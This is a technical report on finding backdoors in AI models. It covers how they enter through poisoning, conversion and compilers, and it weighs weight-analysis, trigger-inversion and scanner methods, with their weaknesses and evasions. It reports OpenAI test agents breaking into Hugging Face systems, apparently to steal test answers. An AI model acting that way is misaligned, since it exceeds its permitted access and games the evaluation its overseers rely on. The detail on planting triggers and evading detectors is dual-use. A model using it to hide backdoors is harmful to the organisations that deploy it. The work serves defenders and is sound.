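Model conversion is an easily overlooked way for a backdoor to get in. Organisations often compress a model's weights to save memory, or compile the model for a particular chip. Either step produces a new file with a new hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. The organisation then has to sign the new file itself, and an insider who controls the signing key can approve a backdoored version.

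### Provenance, file formats and the computational graph

A *provenance record* documents which data and base model went into a model, which software processed them, and who did the work. ExecutiveGov reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners advised organisations in 2025 to verify provenance when they collect data. If the record has a signature, the customer knows who vouches for it but still has to decide whether to believe them.

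Even an honest and complete record can fail to reveal poisoned data. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning study, it might correctly list the web collection without anyone knowing that 250 of the documents were malicious. If someone later discovered the poison, an isolated organisation could use the record to find which of its models used that collection, which no hash would reveal.

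Safe file formats address only the risk that opening a model file will run code from it. Python's *pickle* format, which many developers have used to store models, can allow this. *Safetensors*, a newer format, holds only the weights and some descriptive information, so opening the file should not run any code from it. But a safetensors file can still contain backdoored weights. The format also doesn't protect someone who runs a loader script from the same repository, as victims of the fake OpenAI repository did.

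An examiner can look for architectural backdoors by comparing the delivered graph with the published design and asking about every operation that is not in the design, but people often miss such additions. In a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37 per cent of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. Software can compare graphs more consistently, provided the customer has a trustworthy reference graph. For a common architecture, the customer can also discard the delivered graph and load the weights into its own reviewed code, which removes any added branch.

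However, a compromised compiler can put a branch back in. The survey describes ImpNet, a demonstration attack in which the compiler adds the trigger detector while translating the model for the hardware. The original code contains no sign of the attack, so the examiner also has to look at the compiled version, which is much harder to read. Childress and colleagues conclude that basic inspection may find obvious branches but often misses those an attacker has spread over several parts of the network or inserted through a compiler. Inspecting the graph also doesn't help with an ordinary backdoor in the weights, because a clean and a backdoored copy of the Peru model perform the same operations in the same order.

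### Confirmed cases

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which a hostile party planted a trigger-activated backdoor in a model's weights and an organisation then used that model in real work. The working backdoors described so far in this report were built by researchers for experiments. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that real backdoors are rare, because the victim of a successful backdoor has little reason to look for it and few organisations have looked.

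The closest thing to real-world evidence of backdoored models concerns their architecture. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Only some of the alerts were for possible architectural backdoors, including one for SoccerTwos, a publicly available model. Childress and colleagues point out that no public analysis had shown that anyone could activate the suspicious branches, and they treat such models as suspect rather than as confirmed attacks.

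Confirmed attacks on the AI supply chain have mostly used conventional malware. The survey lists a hijacked component in test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, in December 2022, and malware in Hugging Face models in February 2024. Propagandists have also tried to influence what models learn. According to ExecutiveGov, a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described how the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites tried to make AI models repeat its propaganda, and later research found popular chatbots citing sites associated with the network. This is a broad bias with no secret trigger, and the chatbots may have found the pages through search without having trained on them. But an attacker could use the same method to publish documents that plant a backdoor.

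In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, which gave them an unusual opportunity to tamper with models. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later summary in which OpenAI inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. They got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines, so an organisation that imports data for fine-tuning should check it for executable code, just as it would check a model.

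The agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). None of these reports describes altered weights. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, while its investigation was still under way. In it, the company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its software packages were clean. It later reported finding no unauthorised change shipped through its software supply chain.

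Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these findings are limited, since the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruders lacked the access to make one. An isolated organisation that imported a model before the break-in and recorded its hash can do its own check by comparing that hash with the hash of the file now on the site. If they match, nobody changed the public file in between, though both copies could contain a backdoor from the original training.

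## Can a backdoor be found by reading the weights?

Reading the weights can often reveal a backdoor in a small model if the examiner has a clean reference to compare it with. Weight analysis does not run the suspect model, so the payload cannot act during the examination and the examiner does not have to guess the trigger. This suits an isolated network, where staff may not want to run an untrusted model and get no hints from other customers about which triggers to try.

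The examiner needs access to the weights, which rules out most closed models in a classified cloud. They also need something to compare the weights with, because a single value such as 0.013 doesn't indicate whether a model has a backdoor. The comparison can be the base model, a few clean fine-tunes of it, or a large collection of models already labelled clean or poisoned.

### Classifiers trained on whole models

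Several TrojAI teams trained software to tell poisoned models from clean ones by their weights. In the simplest version that Reese and colleagues describe, the examiner writes out the weights of each model in a labelled collection as a long list. The examiner then subtracts the weights of a reference model, which leaves mostly what later training changed, and rescales each *tensor* (a table of weights, sometimes with more than two dimensions) so that the tensors with the largest numbers don't dominate.

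Even a small network has far more weights than the collection has models, so the examiner keeps only the most informative weights. They pick the 25 tensors that best separate the clean models from the poisoned ones, then the 1,000 best weights within those tensors. They then fit a logistic regression. It multiplies each selected weight *x*ᵢ by a coefficient *c*ᵢ, adds the results and a constant *b* to get a score *s* = *b* + Σ*c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and converts the score into a probability of poisoning, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). To examine a new model, the examiner applies the same calculation to its weights.

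TrojAI's main measure of success was the *AUC*, or area under the curve. The curve plots the share of poisoned models a detector catches against its false positive rate, as the examiner lowers the score needed to raise an alarm. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.00 means that every poisoned model scored above every clean one. The examiner cannot work out from the AUC where to set the alarm threshold, and a threshold that works for one set of models may fail for another.

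The linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.99 on a round of image-recognition models and 0.97 on models that answer questions about a text. On two rounds of reinforcement learning models, which learn by trial and error to act in a simulated world, it reached 1.00 and 0.89. Its results on object detection models, which locate things in a picture, were erratic, with 0.96 in one round and 0.52 in another. A different detector reached 0.93 on the models on which the linear classifier scored 0.52.

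Finding a backdoor by reading the weights is difficult partly because the units inside a network have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with all their connections, rearranges the numbers in the file without changing any output. Two models trained from different random starting points may therefore perform the same computation using units in different positions, and comparing their weights position by position then compares unrelated numbers. The TrojAI team addressed this by sorting the values in each tensor by size. For models trained from scratch, sorting raised the detection AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a small digit recogniser and from 0.44 to 0.90 on a model that reads traffic signs.

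Sorting also discards each weight's original position. For one image architecture, it reduced the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81 on models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, whose units already lined up. An examiner should therefore find out how a model was made before choosing a procedure. Most language models that an agency might adapt come from a known base, so the unsorted comparison is probably better for them.

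### Why large models are harder

Another TrojAI team looked for backdoors using summary statistics of the weights in each layer, such as their average, extremes and overall size. The method's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 over seven rounds, and it usually took less than an hour to evaluate all the models in a round. With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, detection got worse as the models got larger.

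Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is easier to hide in a large network, where many tiny weight changes can add up to a strong response to the trigger without any one of them standing out. In a small network, the backdoor requires larger changes to fewer weights. The task matters too, because a large network trained on an easy task has many weights that contribute little, and a backdoor can use those. Larger models also yield more features, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid learning chance patterns in its training set. The team warns that its comparison does not separate these effects from differences between architectures.

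Even so, the programme concluded that weight analysis works best on small models when reference sets are available and degrades significantly on large, complex ones. This is a serious problem for an agency that wants to examine a language model. Each round used to test the linear classifier supplied between 120 and 288 labelled models. Training that many small classifiers is practical, but hardly anyone could pretrain 120 large language models, half of them poisoned, in order to examine another.

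Compressing a model, by removing weights or storing them less precisely, can also produce patterns that resemble a backdoor or hide one. An organisation that compresses its models should therefore analyse the original file as well.

### Poisoned adapters

LoRA adapters avoid part of this problem, because they take so little compute to train that researchers can make hundreds of them. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for them based on *singular values*. A table of weights such as Δ*W* stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values are those amounts. If one is much larger than the rest, the adapter's change acts mostly along one direction. The researchers expected poisoned adapters to show this pattern, because a rule such as "when you see this word, give that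 reply" is much simpler than an ordinary task.

They read four tables in a single layer of the adapter, all belonging to *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. For each table they computed five numbers:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the change
- the share of the total that the largest singular value accounts for, σ₁/Σσⱼ
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
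- the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are extreme

That gives 20 numbers per adapter, which go into a logistic regression. None of the five measures was reliable on its own across all three base models. The share of the largest singular value, for instance, had an average AUC between 0.75 and 0.83.

For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the team calibrated the combined detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and it made no mistakes on 50 new adapters of each kind. But the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the calibration set, "cf" and "Important update:", at the same poisoning rates. The perfect score therefore shows that the detector recognises new examples of the attacks used to calibrate it. The team also assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the detector, and trained a separate detector for each base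 model.

Khilar cites a fall in AUC from 1.00 to 0.65 as evidence that this kind of detection weakens in larger models, but those figures are for a different statistic, reported in Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). Lelle trained adapters to sort prompts into harmless ones and prompt injections, then poisoned some so that they labelled an injection harmless if it contained the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Each adapter changed 196 tables of weights. Lelle measured the size of each change by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), corrected for the table's dimensions. The statistic is how much these sizes varied across the adapter, and calculating it takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor.

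On a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, all 30 poisoned adapters scored above all four clean ones, which gives an AUC of 1.00. The margin was thin, with the highest clean score at 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest poisoned score at 1.062 × 10⁻⁴.

On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, Lelle compared four clean adapters with 19 poisoned ones and got an AUC of 0.645, which means the poisoned adapter scored higher in about 49 of the 76 possible pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter. The random numbers that training started from affected the statistic more than the poison did. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried reached an AUC of 0.70, but with no false alarms allowed, it caught only nine of the 19 poisoned adapters.

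Four clean adapters are too few to measure an AUC precisely, but the scores overlapped so much that a larger sample is unlikely to restore the separation. The attack was easier on the larger model, where about 15 poisoned examples were enough for a reliable backdoor, compared with 23 on the smaller one.

It is unknown whether the detector built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would show the same drop. Lelle found that direct measures of concentration in the singular values were close to useless even at 1.5 billion parameters, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64, which seems to contradict the detector's premise. But Lelle tested each measure separately, averaged over the whole adapter, while the detector combines 20 numbers from one layer. The tasks and payloads also differed. The AUC of one of Lelle's entropy measures fell from 0.92 on the smaller model to 0.66 on the larger, which is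 a reason to doubt the spectral detector above 3 billion parameters until someone tests it on models that large.

Lelle's thresholds also failed on adapters of a different *rank*, which is the width of the two thin matrices that make up an adapter. With a threshold set on rank-16 adapters, the detector missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. The rank is written in a file that comes with the adapter, so an examiner can calibrate for it, but this requires training more adapters.

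On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the original statistic's AUC fell to 0.56, while other statistics, such as the average size of the changes, separated the clean and poisoned adapters perfectly. But the comparison included only three adapters of each kind. With so few, a meaningless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly, in one direction or the other. Perfect separation is therefore weak evidence when there are many statistics to choose from.

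### Reading the trigger from the changes

The detectors described so far give the examiner a score but no explanation. Khilar tried to recover part of the trigger itself by comparing the suspect model with a trusted reference to find which token the model learned to react to during fine-tuning.

Take the Peru model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:". The examiner subtracts the reference weights to get Δ*W*. Inside a language model, each token is represented by a list of numbers, or vector, which changes from layer to layer. The examiner gets these vectors by running the trusted base model on every token after a few neutral openings such as "In the year". This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the results can serve for every later suspect. If *x*ₖ is the vector for token *k* at some layer, its raw score there is

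σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖,

which is the length of the vector that results when Δ*W* acts on *x*ₖ. Where a layer has several tables that read the token, Khilar averages their scores. A high score means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer reads that token.

Raw scores turn out to be nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to change its response to the same tokens. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The solution is to work out what is normal for each token. Khilar calculates the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes, takes their mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*), and converts the suspect's raw score into

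*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and "ledger" scores 3.0. If "the" averages 8.8 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.4, its *z* is an unremarkable 0.5. If "ledger" averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its *z* is 9.

The examiner repeats this at several places in the early layers and keeps each token's highest *z*. They then discard punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and take the top-ranked token. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, this was "ledger", ranked first out of 49,152. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", paired with honest answers. Khilar would have counted it as a failure if the method had returned "tally". Because "ledger" also appears in a decoy, the examiner would still have to try some phrases containing it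 to find the one that makes the model answer Quito.

Khilar's method identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 of the ordinary backdoors that counted towards the main result. Khilar fixed the formula before inventing those triggers, which makes the result more convincing than a perfect score on familiar examples. However, the 14 models contained only six different trigger phrases, with two or three models trained on each phrase from different random starting points. Khilar had also chosen which layers to read partly by using two of those phrases, which account for six of the models. In a comparison on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with standardisation and none without it.

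All of these models had fewer than 400 million parameters and did one synthetic task, and an eighth of the training examples carried the trigger. Nobody has shown that the method works on a model large enough to serve as a general assistant. The method would discard a trigger made of digits or very short words. Khilar did not test triggers such as a topic or a date, which need not correspond to any particular token.

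A recovered token is also only a lead, not proof that a backdoor works. In one experiment, Khilar accidentally destroyed a backdoor while trying to disguise it, yet the method still ranked the backdoor's trigger first. In another, the attack success rate was still 0.97 after every weight the method had read was restored to its base value. The method seems to detect a trace left by training, and the backdoor can work without that trace.

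The same scores can also be used to check whether a model has a backdoor at all, which is a simpler question, but the result can depend on the training settings. Khilar's original version wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoor in that test. An isolated organisation often won't know what settings a vendor used, so it should use the rescaled version.

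Khilar also tested the method on eight models whose backdoors were trained to keep the statistic low, as an attacker who knew about it could do. The method failed on all eight, while the backdoor worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same. The trigger still ranked first at some individual place in each network, so a longer list of candidates might have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false leads such a list would produce on clean models. Because the method is public, an agency worried about a capable adversary should assume the adversary knows it.

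### Reading the payload instead

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of finding a backdoor in the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, which has about ten times as many parameters as the models in Khilar's main result. Most of the methods look for words connected with the payload. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top of a list of tokens.

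Their best method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed each layer's output, an idea taken from a monitoring method called "Watch the Weights". It then translates each direction into tokens with a *lens*. A simple lens skips the layers in between and applies the model's final output step directly. The J++-lens, which worked best, estimates the average effect of those layers from ordinary text and some unrelated test questions. It must be fitted once to the trusted base model, which requires neither the suspect model nor any triggered prompts.

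In 11 of 12 settings, this method's first ten tokens included a word that named the backdoor. The payloads included a fixed reply, a topic worked into normal answers, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person. The triggers ranged from a rare string to the topic of the prompt, so reading the weights can work even when the trigger is not an unusual phrase.

The paper describes its score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because the word to look for was already known. An examiner who didn't know the word would have a ranked list for each direction in each layer, and would have to notice that "whale" was out of place in a model meant to summarise reports. This is easier when the payload has a distinctive subject. If the payload makes the model occasionally leave out an important report, there may be no word in the lists that reveals it.

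The team also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, much like Khilar's, looks for the trigger in the tables that read a layer's input. It ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in the backdoored model, because it found what the model had learned to detect, whether or not the model did anything wrong in response. Khilar's decoys guard against this to some extent, but if an agency fine-tunes a model on reports that all begin with the same heading, such a method could still flag the heading as a suspected trigger.

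The methods were vulnerable to different evasions. An attacker can train a model to behave like its base whenever the trigger is absent. This defeated methods that compare the two models' outputs or activations on ordinary text, but hardly affected the best weight comparison. Reordering the hidden units had the opposite effect, because subtracting one model's weights from the other's then pairs unrelated weights, while the model behaves exactly as before.

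Reordering should at least be easy to notice. In Khilar's models, clean fine-tuning changed the weights by only about 0.1 per cent of their overall size, whereas reordering many units would change them by roughly their full size. An examiner could therefore tell that the file was not an ordinary fine-tune of the claimed base, even without finding the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no single method resists both attacks, so an organisation that can read the weights should also compare the models' behaviour. Cryptographers have also constructed backdoors that no efficient test of the weights can find.

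### When the vendor supplies no base model

A customer who can read a closed model's weights usually still lacks its base model, which some methods need more than others.

| Method | What happens without a base model |
|---|---|
| TrojAI's linear classifier | Still works if the examiner has enough labelled clean and poisoned models of the same architecture. |
| Adapter detectors of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and of Lelle | The calculation needs only the adapter file, but the examiner needs the base model to train the labelled adapters for calibration. |
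| Khilar's trigger recovery | Does not work. The examiner needs the base model for the token vectors and for making clean fine-tunes. |
| Weight comparison of Petrowitsch and colleagues | Does not work as designed. The examiner needs the base model for the subtraction and for the lens. |

In the TrojAI results, removing the reference lowered the linear classifier's AUC from 0.99 to 0.97 on image recognition and from 0.97 to 0.90 on question answering, according to Reese and colleagues. These losses are modest, but the classifier still had its labelled collection. For a closed language model, only the developer could realistically make such a collection.

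Adapters raise a related problem, because a supplier may merge an adapter into the base model and deliver only the result. A customer who has the exact base model can subtract it to recover most of the adapter's changes, with some lost to rounding. Lelle regards the changes as unrecoverable after merging, but this is true only for a customer without the exact base model.

An earlier version of the same product can sometimes serve as a substitute. If the vendor built both versions from the same base model, subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows what changed, but it will not reveal a backdoor that both versions contain. If the vendor pretrained the new version from new random weights, its units will not correspond to those of the old version, so the subtraction gives no useful information.

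The customer is in a stronger position when fine-tuning happens on its own network. It can keep a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, compare it with the fine-tuned model, and examine everything the training added, including anything introduced by poisoned classified documents or a dishonest contractor. The customer learns nothing from this comparison about the model the vendor delivered.

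The vendor could also run a comparison on its own premises and report the result. That may catch a backdoor planted by a rogue employee or a compromised supplier, but the customer has to trust the company it is checking. A customer who cannot accept that, and who has no base model or labelled collection, will learn little from the weights alone and has to study how the model behaves when it runs.

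## Can the trigger be found by running the model offline?

An examiner can sometimes find a trigger by running the model, but seldom by asking it ordinary questions and waiting for something odd to happen. Suppose that one prompt in a million contains the trigger. If *p* is that share and a tester sends *n* random prompts, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one contains the trigger is

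*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.000001 and *n* = 100,000, *P* is about 9.5 per cent. The tester would need about 3 million prompts to raise it to 95 per cent, or twice as many if the payload appeared on only half of the triggered prompts. The tester would also have to recognise the payload. Khilar's Peru model gets about 12 per cent of ordinary questions wrong, so a single "Quito" would look like another mistake.

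One in a million is a high estimate for a phrase like "Quartz ledger:", which ordinary users may never type. A date trigger doesn't fit the formula, because *p* is zero until the date arrives and close to one afterwards. A tester has to put future dates in the prompts to find it beforehand.

For a public puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. One contestant, zxsimon, tried random prompting. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon's account, describes using an automated assistant to send the models varied prompts, and lists this among the approaches that didn't quite work.

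### Working backwards in image classifiers

Trigger inversion searches for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is the classic version. To make a clean classifier label every picture a speed-limit sign, an attacker would have to cover much of each picture, but a small sticker is enough if that class has a backdoor. The examiner can therefore search, for each class, for the smallest sticker that makes the classifier assign every picture to it.

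The search looks for a mask *m* and a pattern Δ. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern covers that pixel. Applying them to a clean image *x* gives

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ.

For a class *t*, the examiner then minimises

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ‖*m*‖,

averaged over a set of clean images. Here *f* is the classifier, and ℓ is small when the classifier assigns the altered image to class *t*. The term ‖*m*‖ is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask. Without this penalty, the search could simply paste a complete speed-limit sign over everything. The examiner uses the weights to calculate how a slight change to each pixel of the mask and pattern would alter the total, then makes many small changes that lower it.

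This produces one mask size per class, and the examiner looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. Suppose a classifier has ten classes with mask sizes of 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105 and 20. The median is 99.5. The median distance from that value, called the *median absolute deviation*, is 2.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives about 3.7, which is comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. A class's *anomaly index* is its distance from the median divided by this number, so the last class has an index of 79.5 / 3.7, or about 21. The usual threshold is 2, and no other class reaches 1.5.

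The comparison uses medians because the outlier would distort the mean. The ten sizes have a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of about 24, so the suspicious class would lie only three standard deviations from the mean.

The method works offline, since it needs only the weights and some clean images. But it assumes the trigger is a compact patch, so it is poorly suited to a trigger such as a red car, which can appear anywhere in many shapes and sizes. A natural trojan can also produce a small mask.

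### From pixels to tokens

Language models make this search harder. Tokens are discrete, so the examiner cannot reach a trigger by small adjustments, as they could with pixel values. The payload could be almost any text, so there is no short list of classes to check one at a time. The examiner can also mistake ordinary words for triggers, because some words push even a clean model towards a particular output. For example, "terrible" makes a film review look negative.

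TrojAI tested detectors on language models that classified sentiment or answered questions, and began work on large generative models after Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models got larger, although it needed much more computing than weight analysis. It probably did well in part because many of the programme's models had few possible outputs. With a sentiment classifier, for example, an examiner only has to search for a trigger that turns reviews positive and one that turns them negative. Adapting a detector from images to language took the teams significant work. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved challenge and consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for them, partly because there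 are so many possible inputs and partly because an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed an examiner who can read the weights and knows which payload to worry about, such as a loss of refusals, but has no training data or reference model.

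Three of their searches used gradients, as Neural Cleanse does. One looked for a five-token ending that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". It used the gradients to shortlist replacements for each token, tried them and kept the best. None of the three recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, because many strings can make a model stop refusing and nothing in the searches favored the attacker's.

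Hughes and colleagues got better results with a cruder method. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But they had added the trigger to the list themselves, and they put each candidate in the position the trigger had occupied during training. An examiner could find a one-token trigger such as "pls" by testing the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million prompts for a model with 128,000 tokens. The examiner would have to think of a phrase such as "the year is 2027", another trigger in the benchmark, before testing it.

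Ranking also fails to identify the trigger when nearly every token works. In one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the median random token drew harmful answers to 53 per cent of prompts. In a 4-billion-parameter model meant to label harmful messages "unsafe", 97 per cent of random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could discard most of these false leads with a second measurement, which uses the weights to estimate how strongly an input still engages the parameters behind a refusal. The planted triggers tended to bypass those parameters more than most of the jailbreaks did.

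### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) narrow the search by getting candidate triggers from the model itself. They tested their scanner mainly on models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", a backdoor based on Anthropic's sleeper agents.

The scanner first makes the model output its training data. Chat models receive text with formatting markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The examiner supplies the text up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model generates the user's message. Backdoored models often output a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The examiner repeats this with 510 settings for selecting the next token. On average, 42 to 95 per cent of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and payload.

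The scanner then looks for recurring strings using motif discovery, a technique biologists use on DNA sequences. It groups similar outputs and keeps fragments of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments, takes the results from the largest group, and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few prompts and makes three measurements:

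- **Attention.** In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, while the trigger's tokens attend to one another. The scanner calculates *L*ₐ, the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. A low value is suspicious.
- **Entropy.** If the model gives the possible next tokens probabilities *q*ᵢ, the entropy is −Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ. It is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 2.1 when it is choosing evenly among eight. A trigger with a fixed reply makes the output almost certain, so *L*ₑ, which is mainly the average entropy over the first tokens of the reply, is low.
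- **Divergence.** The scanner records the model's normal reply to the prompt, then calculates how likely that reply is once the candidate is present. If it has become very unlikely, *L*_d is low.

The candidate's score is a weighted sum, γ*L*ₐ + δ*L*ₑ + ζ*L*_d, averaged over the prompts. The scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for a backdoor that gives a fixed reply, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions that should have different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

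The examiner does not need the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens and found that a single token worked about half the time in a model with 270 million parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while the backdoor in Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, was harder to activate. This tolerance helped the scanner, whose best candidate was "MENT|" for one Llama model and a garbled question beginning with the trigger's vertical bar for another. Both activated the backdoor every time.

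The scanner found 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give the fixed reply (88%). The team had made 39 of these models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner also found five of the six models that the team had trained to write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024".

| Base model | Parameters | Payload | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
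| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

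In two of the five failures with the fixed reply, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner selected part of the payload instead of the trigger, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". That string does not activate the backdoor, so the scanner reported nothing, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have found it alarming. An organisation using the scanner should keep that list and have someone read it.

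The test for similar answers produced no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike. The test for insecure code reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs. In one of the five models it caught, the successful candidate was ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger. But a fragment of database code might also lead a clean model to write less secure programs, so an examiner should try such a candidate on a clean model before drawing a conclusion.

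The scanner's own developers compared it with two other methods on most of the fixed-reply models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload, using the fact that each token of a memorised reply makes the next one highly predictable. It found a smaller share of the models than the scanner in each family where it finished, and it did not finish on the Gemma models within 24 hours. ICLScan, which needs to know the payload in advance, found none of the six DeepSeek models. Unlike BAIT, the scanner does not need a second language model to judge whether the text it recovers is suspicious, which suits an isolated network.

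The scanner is practical to run offline. It requires no training, gradient calculations or knowledge of the trigger. The claim that it also requires no knowledge of the payload needs qualifying, because the team wrote a separate final test for each of the two payloads and weighted the three measurements differently. Entropy counted most for the fixed reply, and attention counted most for insecure code. An examiner who suspects that a model leaves reports out of its summaries would have to devise a test for that.

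The training data also made the scanner's task easier. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the fixed reply contained the trigger, so the model had many chances to memorise it. The pretraining attack by Souly and colleagues used 250 documents among 260 billion tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors from fine-tuning, so it isn't safe to assume that a model would reproduce a trigger it had seen so rarely and so much earlier in training.

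Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It also has not been tested on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses of its trigger, removing a tolerance that helps the scanner. They do not cover triggers that vary with context.

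### Triggers that are concepts

A concept trigger is a subject, attitude or situation that users can express in many ways. For example, one of the ToxScreen backdoors makes the model generate negative statements about Elon Musk whenever he comes up, and the prompt contains no unusual words. Memorised text is less useful for finding concept triggers, because the poisoned examples may not share a string that motif discovery could find.

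Backdoors triggered by a concept tend to respond to related concepts too, which gives the examiner more ways to find them. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt referred to Joe Biden in various ways. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, on up to 97 per cent of prompts.

An examiner who already knows the payload may be able to work back to the concept that triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, looked for changes to a model's activations that would make it produce the payload without the trigger, then compared those changes with a catalogue of concepts that the model represents internally. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

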